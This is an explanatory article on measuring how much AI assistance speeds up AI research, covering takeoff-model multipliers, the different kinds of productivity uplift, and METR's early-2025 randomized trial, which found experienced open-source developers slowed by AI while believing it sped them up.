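# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

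## What takeoff models need to know about AI research speed

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI companies now hand much of this work to AI itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code entering its codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. AI companies, outside evaluators and forecasters are trying to measure how much this help speeds up the work.

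Much of the interest in measuring how much AI speeds up AI research comes from people who build takeoff models. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI goes from automating research work to far exceeding human ability. It needs a figure for the research speedup, and which figure it needs depends on how AI systems improve.

### Where progress in AI comes from

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) traces AI progress to two sources. The first is training with more computing power ("compute") and more data. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. The second is better methods, such as a new neural network structure, a better training procedure, higher-quality data, or better tools around the finished model. Algorithmic progress is the improvement that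 comes from better methods rather than more compute.

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold performance fixed and track how much the required compute falls. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the best algorithms of 2017 needed one eighteenth of the compute to run that the best algorithms of 2012 had needed for the same results, which means efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Gains from better algorithms and gains from more compute multiply each other, and forecasters often combine them in a measure called effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the example of a new model that uses twice the compute and has algorithms that reach the same performance with half as much, so effective compute grows fourfold.

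*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work behind algorithmic progress into a loop of four stages. Researchers generate and rank ideas, design experiments (mostly by writing code and gathering data), run the experiments, and analyze the results, which suggest new ideas. AI helps more with some stages than others. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to pursue.

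Running the experiments takes computing power, which companies have to ration. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month, in which most of the company's chips are used for the next big training run. Research teams share the rest, and each team does about one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that survive go on to larger tests and eventually into the big run. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use for these tests, and training compute is the computing power used for the big run.

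AI assistance makes researchers' labor more productive. That labor and experiment compute together produce algorithmic progress, which combines with training compute to produce better AI. A speedup at one step does not produce an equal speedup at the next, and this causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

### The AI R&D progress multiplier

Takeoff models need to know how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, the middle step in the chain. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, calls this figure the AI R&D progress multiplier. In early 2026 of the scenario, a fictional company named OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5. Its AI assistants help it make algorithmic progress 50% faster, so it gets as much research progress in 1 week with AI as it would in 1.5 weeks without. The multiplier does not include growth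 in training compute.

*Takeoff Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, defines the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading AI project. One uses AI to speed up algorithmic progress, the other is not allowed to, and neither is allowed to scale up its compute significantly. The multiplier is the number of weeks the project without AI would need to match one week of work in the project with it.

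The multiplier covers the whole research process, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The project without AI may still use AI systems in a static role, for example as the subjects of experiments or as a source of synthetic training data, since human researchers already worked that way. Its staff is the staff the company would have had if hiring had continued on its old trend, so a company that stops hiring because AI does the work cannot use its smaller workforce as the baseline. The definition of the baseline also varies slightly. *AI 2027* compares progress with AI to progress "without AI usage", while one formulation in the supplement rules out only "post-2024 AIs", so the baseline would include any help from 2024 chatbots.

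The multiplier is also a relative speed, which makes large values sound more dramatic than they are. In the scenario's example, human research has been halving the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but only for a short time. If unaided researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after another five to ten years, the AI-assisted project would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

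Nobody can directly measure how much AI multiplies a company's research speed, because no company runs a second copy of itself without AI. People instead measure related quantities and disagree about how to convert them into a multiplier.

### Why the overall pace is a different number

The overall pace of progress is the speed at which AI capabilities improve from better algorithms and more training compute together. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to algorithms. If that is right, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then a multiplier of *m* changes the overall pace by a factor of

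0.5 + 0.5 × *m*.

A multiplier of 1.5 therefore raises the overall pace by only 25%, and a multiplier of 5 triples it. METR's pilot study asked forecasters about a tripling, in which effective compute grows as much in two years as it would in six at the 2018–2024 rate.

The condition about training compute is easy to forget. If a company's training compute began to grow at half its former rate, the company would need a multiplier of 1.5 to keep its old overall pace. An observer who saw only the unchanged pace might conclude that AI was contributing nothing. Conversely, if a burst of new chips sped up progress, an observer might wrongly credit AI assistance.

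### Why one person's speed is a different number

Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance raises some measure of people's work, so 1x means no effect. Even an accurate measurement of how much faster a researcher finishes tasks, which is one of several kinds of uplift, would not give the multiplier on AI research speed that takeoff models need.

Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an extreme case, a superhuman coder. This is an AI system that does any coding task in AI research as well as the best human coder, but much faster and in many copies. They suppose that it makes coding about 100 times faster, and estimate that algorithmic progress then runs only about 5 times faster, because people must still wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

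Most of the fivefold gain comes from using scarce experiment compute better. When code takes no time to write, a company can give all its chips to its most valuable project without leaving them idle between experiments. The authors guess that this speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments and catching bugs before they ruin a run each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments contribute 1.1 to 1.5. But copies of one AI system share their blind spots, which may reduce the speed by up to a fifth. Multiplied together, these guesses give about 5.8, which the authors round down to 5 and describe as a guess.

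They also reach this conclusion by considering a speedup of everything that people do, not only coding. If every researcher worked 30 times faster on the same chips, each would have one thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. They estimate that research with so little compute would run at about 22% of its normal rate, so the overall speedup would be roughly 7 instead of 30. But the evidence for the 22% is weak. It comes from informal polls, one of them with six respondents, adjusted by judgment for the heavier computing needs of frontier companies.

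Some critics extend the bottleneck argument with Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If some task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot help with it, they argue, research can never go more than 10 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the limit holds only if the work stays the same. An AI system that chose much better experiments could more than double progress even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and went no faster. This reply is fair for future systems, but it applies less today if Anthropic is right that AI's strength is still in carrying out experiments that people have chosen.

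### The feedback loop

Takeoff models build on an idea from the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than humans would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. In the modern version, a feedback loop can start before such a machine exists. Better AI does more research work, which yields better algorithms and then better AI, and the loop repeats. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, notes that some observers of today's AI-assisted research see the early stages of this loop, while others see something more mundane.

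The multiplier measures the strength of the feedback loop at a given moment. In their takeoff model, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, with no growth in training compute, and divide that time by the multiplier. For the step from the superhuman coder to an AI system that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, their central guess is 4 years if the step takes any time at all. A constant multiplier of 5 would shorten this to about ten months, and a constant 25, the value they assign to the more advanced system, would shorten it to about two. Their simulation raises the multiplier from 5 to 25 during the step and gives a median of roughly four months.

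Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a different model that also assumes an initial speedup. They start from the moment when AI can replace every researcher at a company, and assume that algorithmic progress then runs between 2 and 32 times faster than it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Each improvement makes the AI researchers better, but further discoveries take more effort because the easy ones are made first. The balance between these two effects is measured by a number, *r*, and progress keeps accelerating only while *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden put *r* between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and estimate the chance of acceleration at around 60%. By their account, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more skeptical, and doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold.

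Both models start from AI that is well beyond a coding assistant, so today's multiplier is not one of their main inputs, but it affects how soon their starting points arrive. At a multiplier of 3, one calendar year brings three years' worth of unaided algorithmic progress, so either starting point would arrive sooner than at 1.1. Today's multiplier also helps test estimates of later ones. If AI already writes most of a company's code but the company's algorithmic progress has barely sped up, then experiment compute or human judgment must be severely limiting progress, and an estimate of 5 for complete automation of coding starts to look too high. A high multiplier now would suggest that these bottlenecks limit progress less than skeptics suppose.

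A high multiplier today is evidence for a faster takeoff and a low one for a slower takeoff, but neither is conclusive. If judgment is the bottleneck, the multiplier could stay low for years and then jump once AI acquires judgment. A high multiplier can also fall if good ideas run out faster than AI researchers improve.

### Four places to take a measurement

Attempts to measure AI's effect fall into four families, and each observes a different part of the chain.

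Randomized trials measure AI's effect on labor, one task at a time. Experimenters give people real work, randomly assign whether they may use AI on each task, and compare how long the tasks take. These trials provide the field's best evidence about cause and effect, but they don't measure whether finishing tasks faster leads to faster algorithmic progress.

Surveys can cover any link, since researchers can ask staff about their own output or their whole company's progress, but the answers are opinions about the link. Chan and colleagues list staff surveys among the more straightforward measurements for a company to start with, and trials among those that take much more effort.

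Work records, such as merged code, logs and transcripts, show what labor produced but not whether it made any model better. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI, a research organization, had language models estimate how long contributions to OpenAI's public Codex software would have taken without AI. It treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

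The measured pace of progress comes at the end of the chain and reflects the combined effect of algorithms and training compute. The leading example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found Anthropic's models improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. An analyst using this measure has to work backwards from the improvement in models, subtracting everything else that could have sped it up.

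Published estimates from the four families range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. Many of them measure different links in the chain, so the range overstates how much they contradict one another.

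## Deciding which kind of speedup to measure

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a staff survey in which its Mythos Preview model raised productivity about fourfold. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research could not tell what the figure meant. It could mean that Anthropic would do just as well if it lost its AI tools but all its technical staff worked four times faster. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he called this very unlikely and guessed that the true factor was about 1.55. If he came to believe it was 4, he would expect AI to take over coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4. The figure could also mean that the median employee would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI. This is a much weaker claim and could easily be true even if the first is false.

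### From percentages to speed factors

Studies report their results in different units, and the percentages are easy to misread. A speed factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time with AI. If a task takes 19% longer with AI, the speed factor is 1/1.19, or 0.84x. If it takes 18% less time, the factor is 1/0.82, or 1.22x. The factor rises steeply as the time saved grows, and an 80% cut in time gives a factor of 5x.

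A "50% boost" in output means getting 1.5x as much done in the same time, whereas a 50% cut in time is a 2x speedup. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a 2025 staff questionnaire, asked about output. Employees could answer, for example, that they got 40–60% more done in the same time, which is a speedup of 1.4x to 1.6x. The top option was "more than 100%", so employees with 2.1x and 10x speedups would have given the same answer.

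### One week, several answers

A hypothetical researcher works 40 hours a week. Before AI, she ran four experiments a week, and each took five hours of coding and five hours of planning and interpretation. AI cuts the coding to one hour per experiment and does not help with the rest. It also lets her build dashboards for browsing her results. Each dashboard takes two hours to build with AI but would take 50 by hand, so she never built one before.

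| Task | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number per week before AI | Number per week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and interpreting an experiment | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Coding an experiment | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Building a dashboard | 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that a dashboard is worth half as much to her team as an experiment, and that a third dashboard would be useless. Suppose also that everyone at her company has the same kind of week. "How much more productive does AI make them?" then has at least these answers:

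| Measure | Test question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed uplift on old tasks | How many times longer would the tasks of a pre-AI week take without AI than with it? | 1.67x |
| Speed uplift on current tasks | How many times longer would the tasks of this week take without AI? | 4x |
| Current work acceleration | If the company redid last week's work without AI, how many times longer would it take? | 4x |
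| Value uplift | How many times more valuable is a week's work with AI than a week's work without it? | 1.75x |
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would all staff have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off? | 1.75x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times as many staff would the company need, without AI, to be equally well off? | 2x |
| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work did AI do? | 25%, 81% or 100% |

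### Timing the tasks

Speed uplift is how much longer a given set of tasks would take without AI, and it depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) separates "old tasks", which people would do on a typical day before AI, from "new tasks", which they do once AI is available. The new tasks include everything people now do, whether or not they use AI for it, so "current tasks" is a clearer name.

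The researcher's old tasks were four experiments. They took 40 hours by hand and would take 24 with AI, a speed uplift of 1.67x. Her current tasks, six experiments and two dashboards, take 40 hours with AI. By hand, the experiments would take 60 hours and the dashboards 100, so the speed uplift is 160/40, or 4x. Both calculations use total hours. Simply averaging the speed factors of her three kinds of task (1x, 5x and 25x) would give about 10x, which would overstate her speedup because she spends 30 of her 40 hours on the part that AI does not speed up.

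Greenblatt's "current work acceleration" applies the second calculation to a whole company. It measures how much slower the company would have been at doing all of last week's work without AI. This is the easiest question to ask staff, since they remember last week, but a company without AI would not have chosen the same work.

### Measuring value instead

Value uplift is how much more valuable a person's total work is with AI than without it. The researcher used to produce four experiments a week. She now produces six experiments and two dashboards, which together are worth seven experiments, so her value uplift is 7/4, or 1.75x.

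Nobody knows exactly what a dashboard is worth, but her choices put limits on its value. With AI, she spends two hours on a dashboard that she could have spent on a third of an experiment, so a dashboard must be worth at least that much to her. Before AI, a dashboard would have taken her 50 hours, enough time for five experiments, and she never built one, so it can't be worth more than five experiments. Her value uplift is therefore between 1.67x, the speed uplift on her old tasks, and 4x, the speed uplift on her current tasks.

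METR gives the general rule:

speed uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speed uplift on current tasks.

Timing the old tasks leaves out the benefit of moving time toward work that AI has made faster. Timing the current tasks exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that a person without AI would have to do work chosen by someone who had it. Economists have the same problem measuring the cost of living. Shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper, so the measured change in prices depends on whether economists use the old shopping basket or the new one. In this comparison, the time a task takes corresponds to its price, and the old and current tasks correspond to the old and new baskets.

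The gap between the two limits grows as AI's help becomes more uneven. In METR's first example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed code changes). If AI doubles the speed of pull requests alone, the limits are 1.33x and 1.5x, close enough that the choice hardly matters. In a second example, AI makes pull requests five times faster, and the limits are 1.67x and 3x. Value uplift is then 2.24x, assuming value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

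Value uplift has more than one definition. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) compares the value of the work directly when it has a natural unit, such as revenue or the number of papers. Otherwise it fixes a level of value and compares the hours needed to reach it with and without AI. With AI, the researcher could match the value of her old week in 22 hours, with three experiments and two dashboards, so her uplift measured in hours is 40/22, or 1.82x. The definitions agree if doing twice as much of every task always doubles the total value, which isn't true in her case because extra dashboards are useless.

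The rule also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. METR warns that people may misjudge how much AI helps, or use it on unsuitable tasks because they want to learn. A researcher who wrongly believed AI was good at writing papers might spend more time on them, and her speed uplift could then be lower on her current tasks than on her old ones. This worry is realistic, because the developers in METR's first randomized trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

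### When people do more of what AI makes cheap

Economists use the term "substitution" for a shift toward tasks that have become faster to do. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives an example from his own work. If he spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand, he appears to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he thinks AI mostly speeds up things he would not otherwise spend time on, so his real gain is much less than a doubling.

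He compares this to making a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota, which helps buyers less than cutting the price of every car. METR now uses "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it fast, and that is worth far less than the time it would have taken by hand. One author of *Formal Uplift* began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app now takes him minutes but would once have taken months. He had built almost none before, which suggests that they were never worth much compared with the time they would have taken.

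Kwa gives two examples of Cadillac tasks in research: METR staff generated a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and they redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He also uses people's choices to estimate the minimum value of such work. If AI makes a task less than 25 times faster, and people choose to spend an hour on it instead of writing important code by hand, each hour of manual work that AI replaces must be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of that coding.

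New work can also be valuable. If the researcher used the same hours for two safety checks worth four experiments each, and each check would have taken as long by hand as a dashboard, her value uplift would be 14/4, or 3.5x, while her speed uplift on old tasks would still be 1.67x. A study that timed only work people did before AI would miss most of the gain.

How much a speedup on some tasks raises total output depends on how well those tasks can replace other work. Cunningham calculates the effect of a fivefold speedup on tasks that took 10% of a person's time before AI. Total output rises by 8.7% if the tasks can't replace other work at all, by 17.5% if people keep spending 10% of their time on them, and by 40% if they are fairly good replacements for other work. If the 10% was instead measured after AI arrived, Cunningham shows that the first and last results swap, so output rises by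 40% when the tasks can't replace other work and by 8.7% when they are fairly good replacements. This is because people whose tasks can't replace one another move time away from the faster ones, so a person who still spends 10% of their time on them must have spent about 36% before.

Dividing work into broad categories can hide substitution within them. Anthropic used transcripts of Claude chats to estimate how much time the model saves, and combined this with data on how workers spend their time. METR reports that Claude regularly helped with about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and cut the time by 80%, which implied a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR objects that the savings may not apply to the rest of each category. A translator might spend the same share of the day translating as before, but give Claude only the passages it handles well. The fivefold speedup on those passages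 would then be weak evidence about the translator's other work.

There is some direct evidence that AI changes which tasks developers choose. In an update on its trials, METR (2026) reports that some developers had moved toward tasks that suit AI agents, so the time saved in the study might not match the value gained. Anthropic included a useful check on this in its 2025 questionnaire by asking staff what share of their work with Claude nobody would have done otherwise.

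### Faster staff or more staff

Value uplift describes one person's work, but a company may also have AI agents doing research that isn't part of any one person's work. Greenblatt's two labor measures cover the whole company. Serial labor acceleration is the factor X at which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having all its staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, X times faster without them. Parallel labor acceleration is defined the same way, except that the company would have X times as many staff instead of faster staff, and the added staff would have similar skills and knowledge of the company.

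Making staff ten times faster is more useful than having ten times as many. One person working at ten times normal speed can do ten people's jobs in turn without explaining anything to nine colleagues, while ten people at normal speed can't always match that person because some steps must wait for earlier ones. If a project consists of five experiments and each takes a week of thought about the previous result, the fast researcher does the thinking in half a week. Ten researchers at normal speed can start ten such projects, but each project still needs five weeks of thinking.

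In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Large teams also duplicate work, and discovering the same algorithm twice adds almost nothing. But new staff can bring different ideas, which extra speed does not. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. This somewhat reduces the advantage of faster researchers over more researchers, but probably doesn't reverse it.

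Adding staff helps less than speeding up existing staff by the same factor, so the same AI tools have a higher parallel labor acceleration than serial labor acceleration. To complete seven experiments a week without AI, the invented researcher would need to work 1.75 times faster, if the company had enough chips to run them. If the company hired more people instead, and coordination then took five hours of everyone's week, each person would complete 3.5 experiments, so the company would need twice as many staff. The gap can be much wider at a large company. If output grew only with the square root of the number of staff, tools with a serial labor acceleration of 3x would have a parallel labor acceleration of 9x.

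A reader of the Redwood Research post pointed out that even these comparisons are imperfect. Faster staff without AI would still write less code than ordinary staff with it, because writing code by hand would still be slow. They would spend the time on other work, so anyone answering the question has to judge whether one company's extra code is worth as much as the other's extra thinking. These measures still let both companies choose their work sensibly, which current work acceleration does not.

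### The fraction of work done by AI

The share of work done by AI depends on how one counts work. The researcher spends 10 of her 40 hours on tasks that use AI, or 25%. If AI writes all her code, its share of the code is 100%. If one counts the time each task would take by hand, AI does 130 of the week's 160 hours of work, or 81%.

AI does 81% of the work, but her value uplift is only 1.75x, well below the roughly 5x implied by people doing the remaining 19%. Much of AI's 81% is dashboards that she would not have built by hand, and AI did none of the planning that fills most of her time. Greenblatt likewise warns that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a serial labor acceleration of 10x. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's new code, but to convert that figure into a speedup, we would need to know what the code is worth and what else the company's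 staff do.

### Choosing before collecting data

These measures need different data, which an evaluator often can't recover later. For example, a log of how long this week's tasks took does not show what people would have done without AI or what the results were worth. METR acknowledges this problem in its randomized trials, where developers may have chosen tasks partly with AI in mind. If so, the results lie somewhere between speed uplift on old tasks and speed uplift on current ones.

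Surveys can ask about value directly, but the question must be clear, because "more done in the same time" could mean more tasks, more code or more useful results. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey, partly because of how the questions were framed. For its own survey of technical workers, METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". It asked how long people would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves working without AI it would take to replace them. METR considers value closer than speed to what matters for AI research, but harder for people to judge.

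Serial labor acceleration is the most useful of these measures for a takeoff model because it covers the whole company and counts value rather than tasks. However, it can't be observed directly, and it still has to be converted into a speedup of algorithmic progress. An evaluator who can only time tasks can ask people to list what they would do without AI, then show them the tools, record what they do with them, and measure the speedup on each list. If people choose their work sensibly, the value uplift lies between the two speedups.

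## Running a randomized trial: METR's early-2025 study of developers

In early 2025, METR timed experienced programmers on their own work and randomly assigned when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had saved them time.

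### Compared with what?

A developer can't do the same task for the first time both with AI and without it, so nobody can directly observe how much AI sped up that task. Ordinary work records are a poor substitute, because developers may mostly use AI on easy tasks, which would be quicker even if AI contributed nothing. Comparing this year's work with last year's is also unreliable, because the developers have gained experience and moved on to other projects.

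Random assignment avoids both problems. When a coin flip decides whether a developer may use AI on a task, neither the task's difficulty nor anything else about it can influence the decision, including things nobody recorded. The two groups of tasks will still differ by chance, but these differences shrink as the number of tasks grows, and statisticians can calculate their likely size.

An experimenter can randomize people or tasks. Giving AI to half of the participants is simple, but some programmers are much faster than others, so such a trial needs many people. METR randomized tasks instead, so each developer worked sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Splitting the 16 developers into two groups would have shown very little, but a few hundred randomized tasks can give a usable estimate. The drawback is that effects that carry over between tasks are hard to detect. For example, a developer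 might learn something about the code while working by hand and then use it on a later task with AI.

### The developers and their tasks

METR looked for regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code is public and often written by volunteers. It found them through its own contacts, online programming communities and the contributor lists of popular projects. The results cover 16 of the 51 people who filled in an initial survey. These 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average and had each made about 1,500 changes to the code. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

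Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They estimated how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it.

This order matters because AI can change how much people appear to produce without changing how much they get done. It may write wordier code, or encourage a developer to split one change into three submissions. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance and measuring how long each one took.

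On tasks where METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none if they thought AI would not help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands. METR supplied subscriptions and a short training session. Developers usually used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, METR banned all generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but allowed ordinary search engines.

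Developers could do the tasks in any order. They submitted the finished code to their projects as usual, where another contributor typically reviewed it. Each developer reported the time they had actively worked before and after the review. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each.

Developers also recorded their screens, which let METR check whether they followed the rules. In the recordings that METR labeled in detail, developers used AI on about five in six of the tasks where it was allowed and on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was banned. The trial therefore measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it on every task. The recordings also confirmed the reported times, since the slowdown on the same set of tasks was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' reports.

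### From recorded times to an estimate

The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, and most of this variation had nothing to do with AI. To separate out AI's effect, Becker and Rush's team used the developers' advance estimates in a regression, a method for relating an outcome to several factors at once:

log(*time*) = α + β × *AI* + δ × log(*forecast*) + *error*

Here *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 if not, and *forecast* is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI. The coefficient β measures the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. Because the equation uses logarithms, the effect is the same percentage for a half-hour task as for a five-hour one. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

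By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, and the regression, which adjusts for these forecasts, reduces it to 19%. This adjustment is safe because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip. An estimate of difficulty made afterwards might depend on whether the developer had used AI.

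A swing from 34% to 19% also shows how noisy the data are. METR tried other versions of the regression and got similar results. About 12% of tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so METR had to estimate the time they would take after review. Assuming an extra hour for each of these tasks in one group and no extra time in the other moved the estimate only to 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

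### What happened and what people believed

METR later restated the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%, or roughly 0.72x to 0.98x as a speed factor. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

Almost nobody expected this. Becker and colleagues compared the measured effect with four sets of estimates:

| Source of estimate | Change in time with AI | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|
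| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more | 0.84x |

The outside experts knew the design of the trial, the projects and roughly how much experience the developers had with AI tools, and METR paid them more for accurate forecasts. But the developers' error after the study is more troubling than the experts', because the developers had just spent many hours doing the work, some of it with AI and some without, and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

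The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They also had some idea of which tasks AI would help with most, though they were far too optimistic about how much it would help overall. AI did not slow them down on the roughly one third of tasks where they expected the largest savings, and the less they expected from AI, the more it slowed them.

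Quentin Anthony, a participant who trains AI models for a living, offered an explanation in an interview with the newsletter Engineering Enablement. He said people enjoy going back and forth with an AI system more than struggling with a bug alone, and they remember the enjoyment rather than the time. He also said that after half an hour of failing to get usable code from a model, a developer is tempted to try for another half hour because of the time already spent. AI sped Anthony up during the trial, and he was shocked to learn that the average effect was a slowdown.

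METR considers the gap between belief and measurement a more robust finding than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown comes close to zero, so the true effect could have been negligible, but even the end most favorable to AI is far from the 20% time saving that developers believed they had made. METR also expected the gap to hold in more settings than the exact 19% slowdown would. It considered making the gap its headline result, but decided that this would play down a slowdown it had measured.

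### Why AI slowed them down

METR examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons within the data. It found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

Four of the five concern how well the tools suited the work. The developers already knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on kinds of tasks they had done often. The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI made stray edits elsewhere in the code. Much of the necessary knowledge was unwritten, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay so that older software kept working. The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One developer wasted at least an hour on an AI attempt before discarding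 it and writing the code by hand.

These problems explain why AI did not help much, but not why it slowed developers down, since they were free to ignore it. The fifth explanation accounts for the slowdown. Developers thought AI was saving them time, so they kept using it when it was not. Some may also have accepted working more slowly because it felt easier, which the study lists among the unclear explanations. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor.

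The screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output (about 4% of their time), and checking and cleaning it up (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

The evidence counts against several other explanations. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI had a slowdown of 24%, so an unfamiliar editor probably did not cause the slowdown. Developers who finished every task they had committed to had a slowdown of 21%, so the result does not seem to come from people abandoning hard tasks in one group. The models were also among the best available when developers did most of the work, in February and March 2025.

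The authors warn against relying on any one of these comparisons. Each uses only part of a small dataset, and with 21 explanations to test, some are likely to look important by chance.

### Objections to the trial

The most popular objection was that the developers had not learned to use the tools. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that 56% of them had never used Cursor. He suggested that the trial mostly measured how much learning Cursor slowed them down. He pointed to the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked faster with AI.

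Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead authors, replied to Willison that some earlier studies had found speedups among people with no more practice than these developers. More than 90% of the participants already had reasonable experience prompting language models, and outside reviewers had considered prompting the main skill before they saw the result. Rush also pointed out a problem with recruiting heavy users, whose ability to work without AI may have weakened. That would make AI look more helpful even if it were no better.

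The data mostly support Rush's view. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers with and without earlier Cursor experience, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The estimated speedup of about 25% for highly experienced users came from one developer. After publication, a second participant told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the estimate to roughly zero. But two people are too few to settle the question, and Rush agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn.

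Other critics said large, familiar codebases are close to the worst case for AI. This objection limits where the result applies but does not show that it is wrong. METR largely agrees with these critics and says its results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. Some participants had such experiences. One developer, using a feature of the version-control software Git for the first time, estimated that the work would have taken three more hours without AI.

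The small sample is a more serious weakness. METR chose its 16 developers partly through its own contacts, so they are not a random sample of any larger group. The main confidence interval mostly reflects chance in which tasks allowed AI. A method that also accounts for chance in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval, which could easily include no effect, since the main interval starts at only +2%. The trial is good evidence against a large speedup in this setting, but only moderate evidence for a slowdown.

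Tasks may have taken longer with AI because developers used it to do better or more ambitious work. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, but a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in six, and more code is not necessarily better. If expanding tasks had caused the slowdown, AI should have slowed the developers who reported expanding their tasks more than it slowed the others, but it slowed them less. The authors saw no obvious difference in the quality of the submitted code. Revisions after review took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

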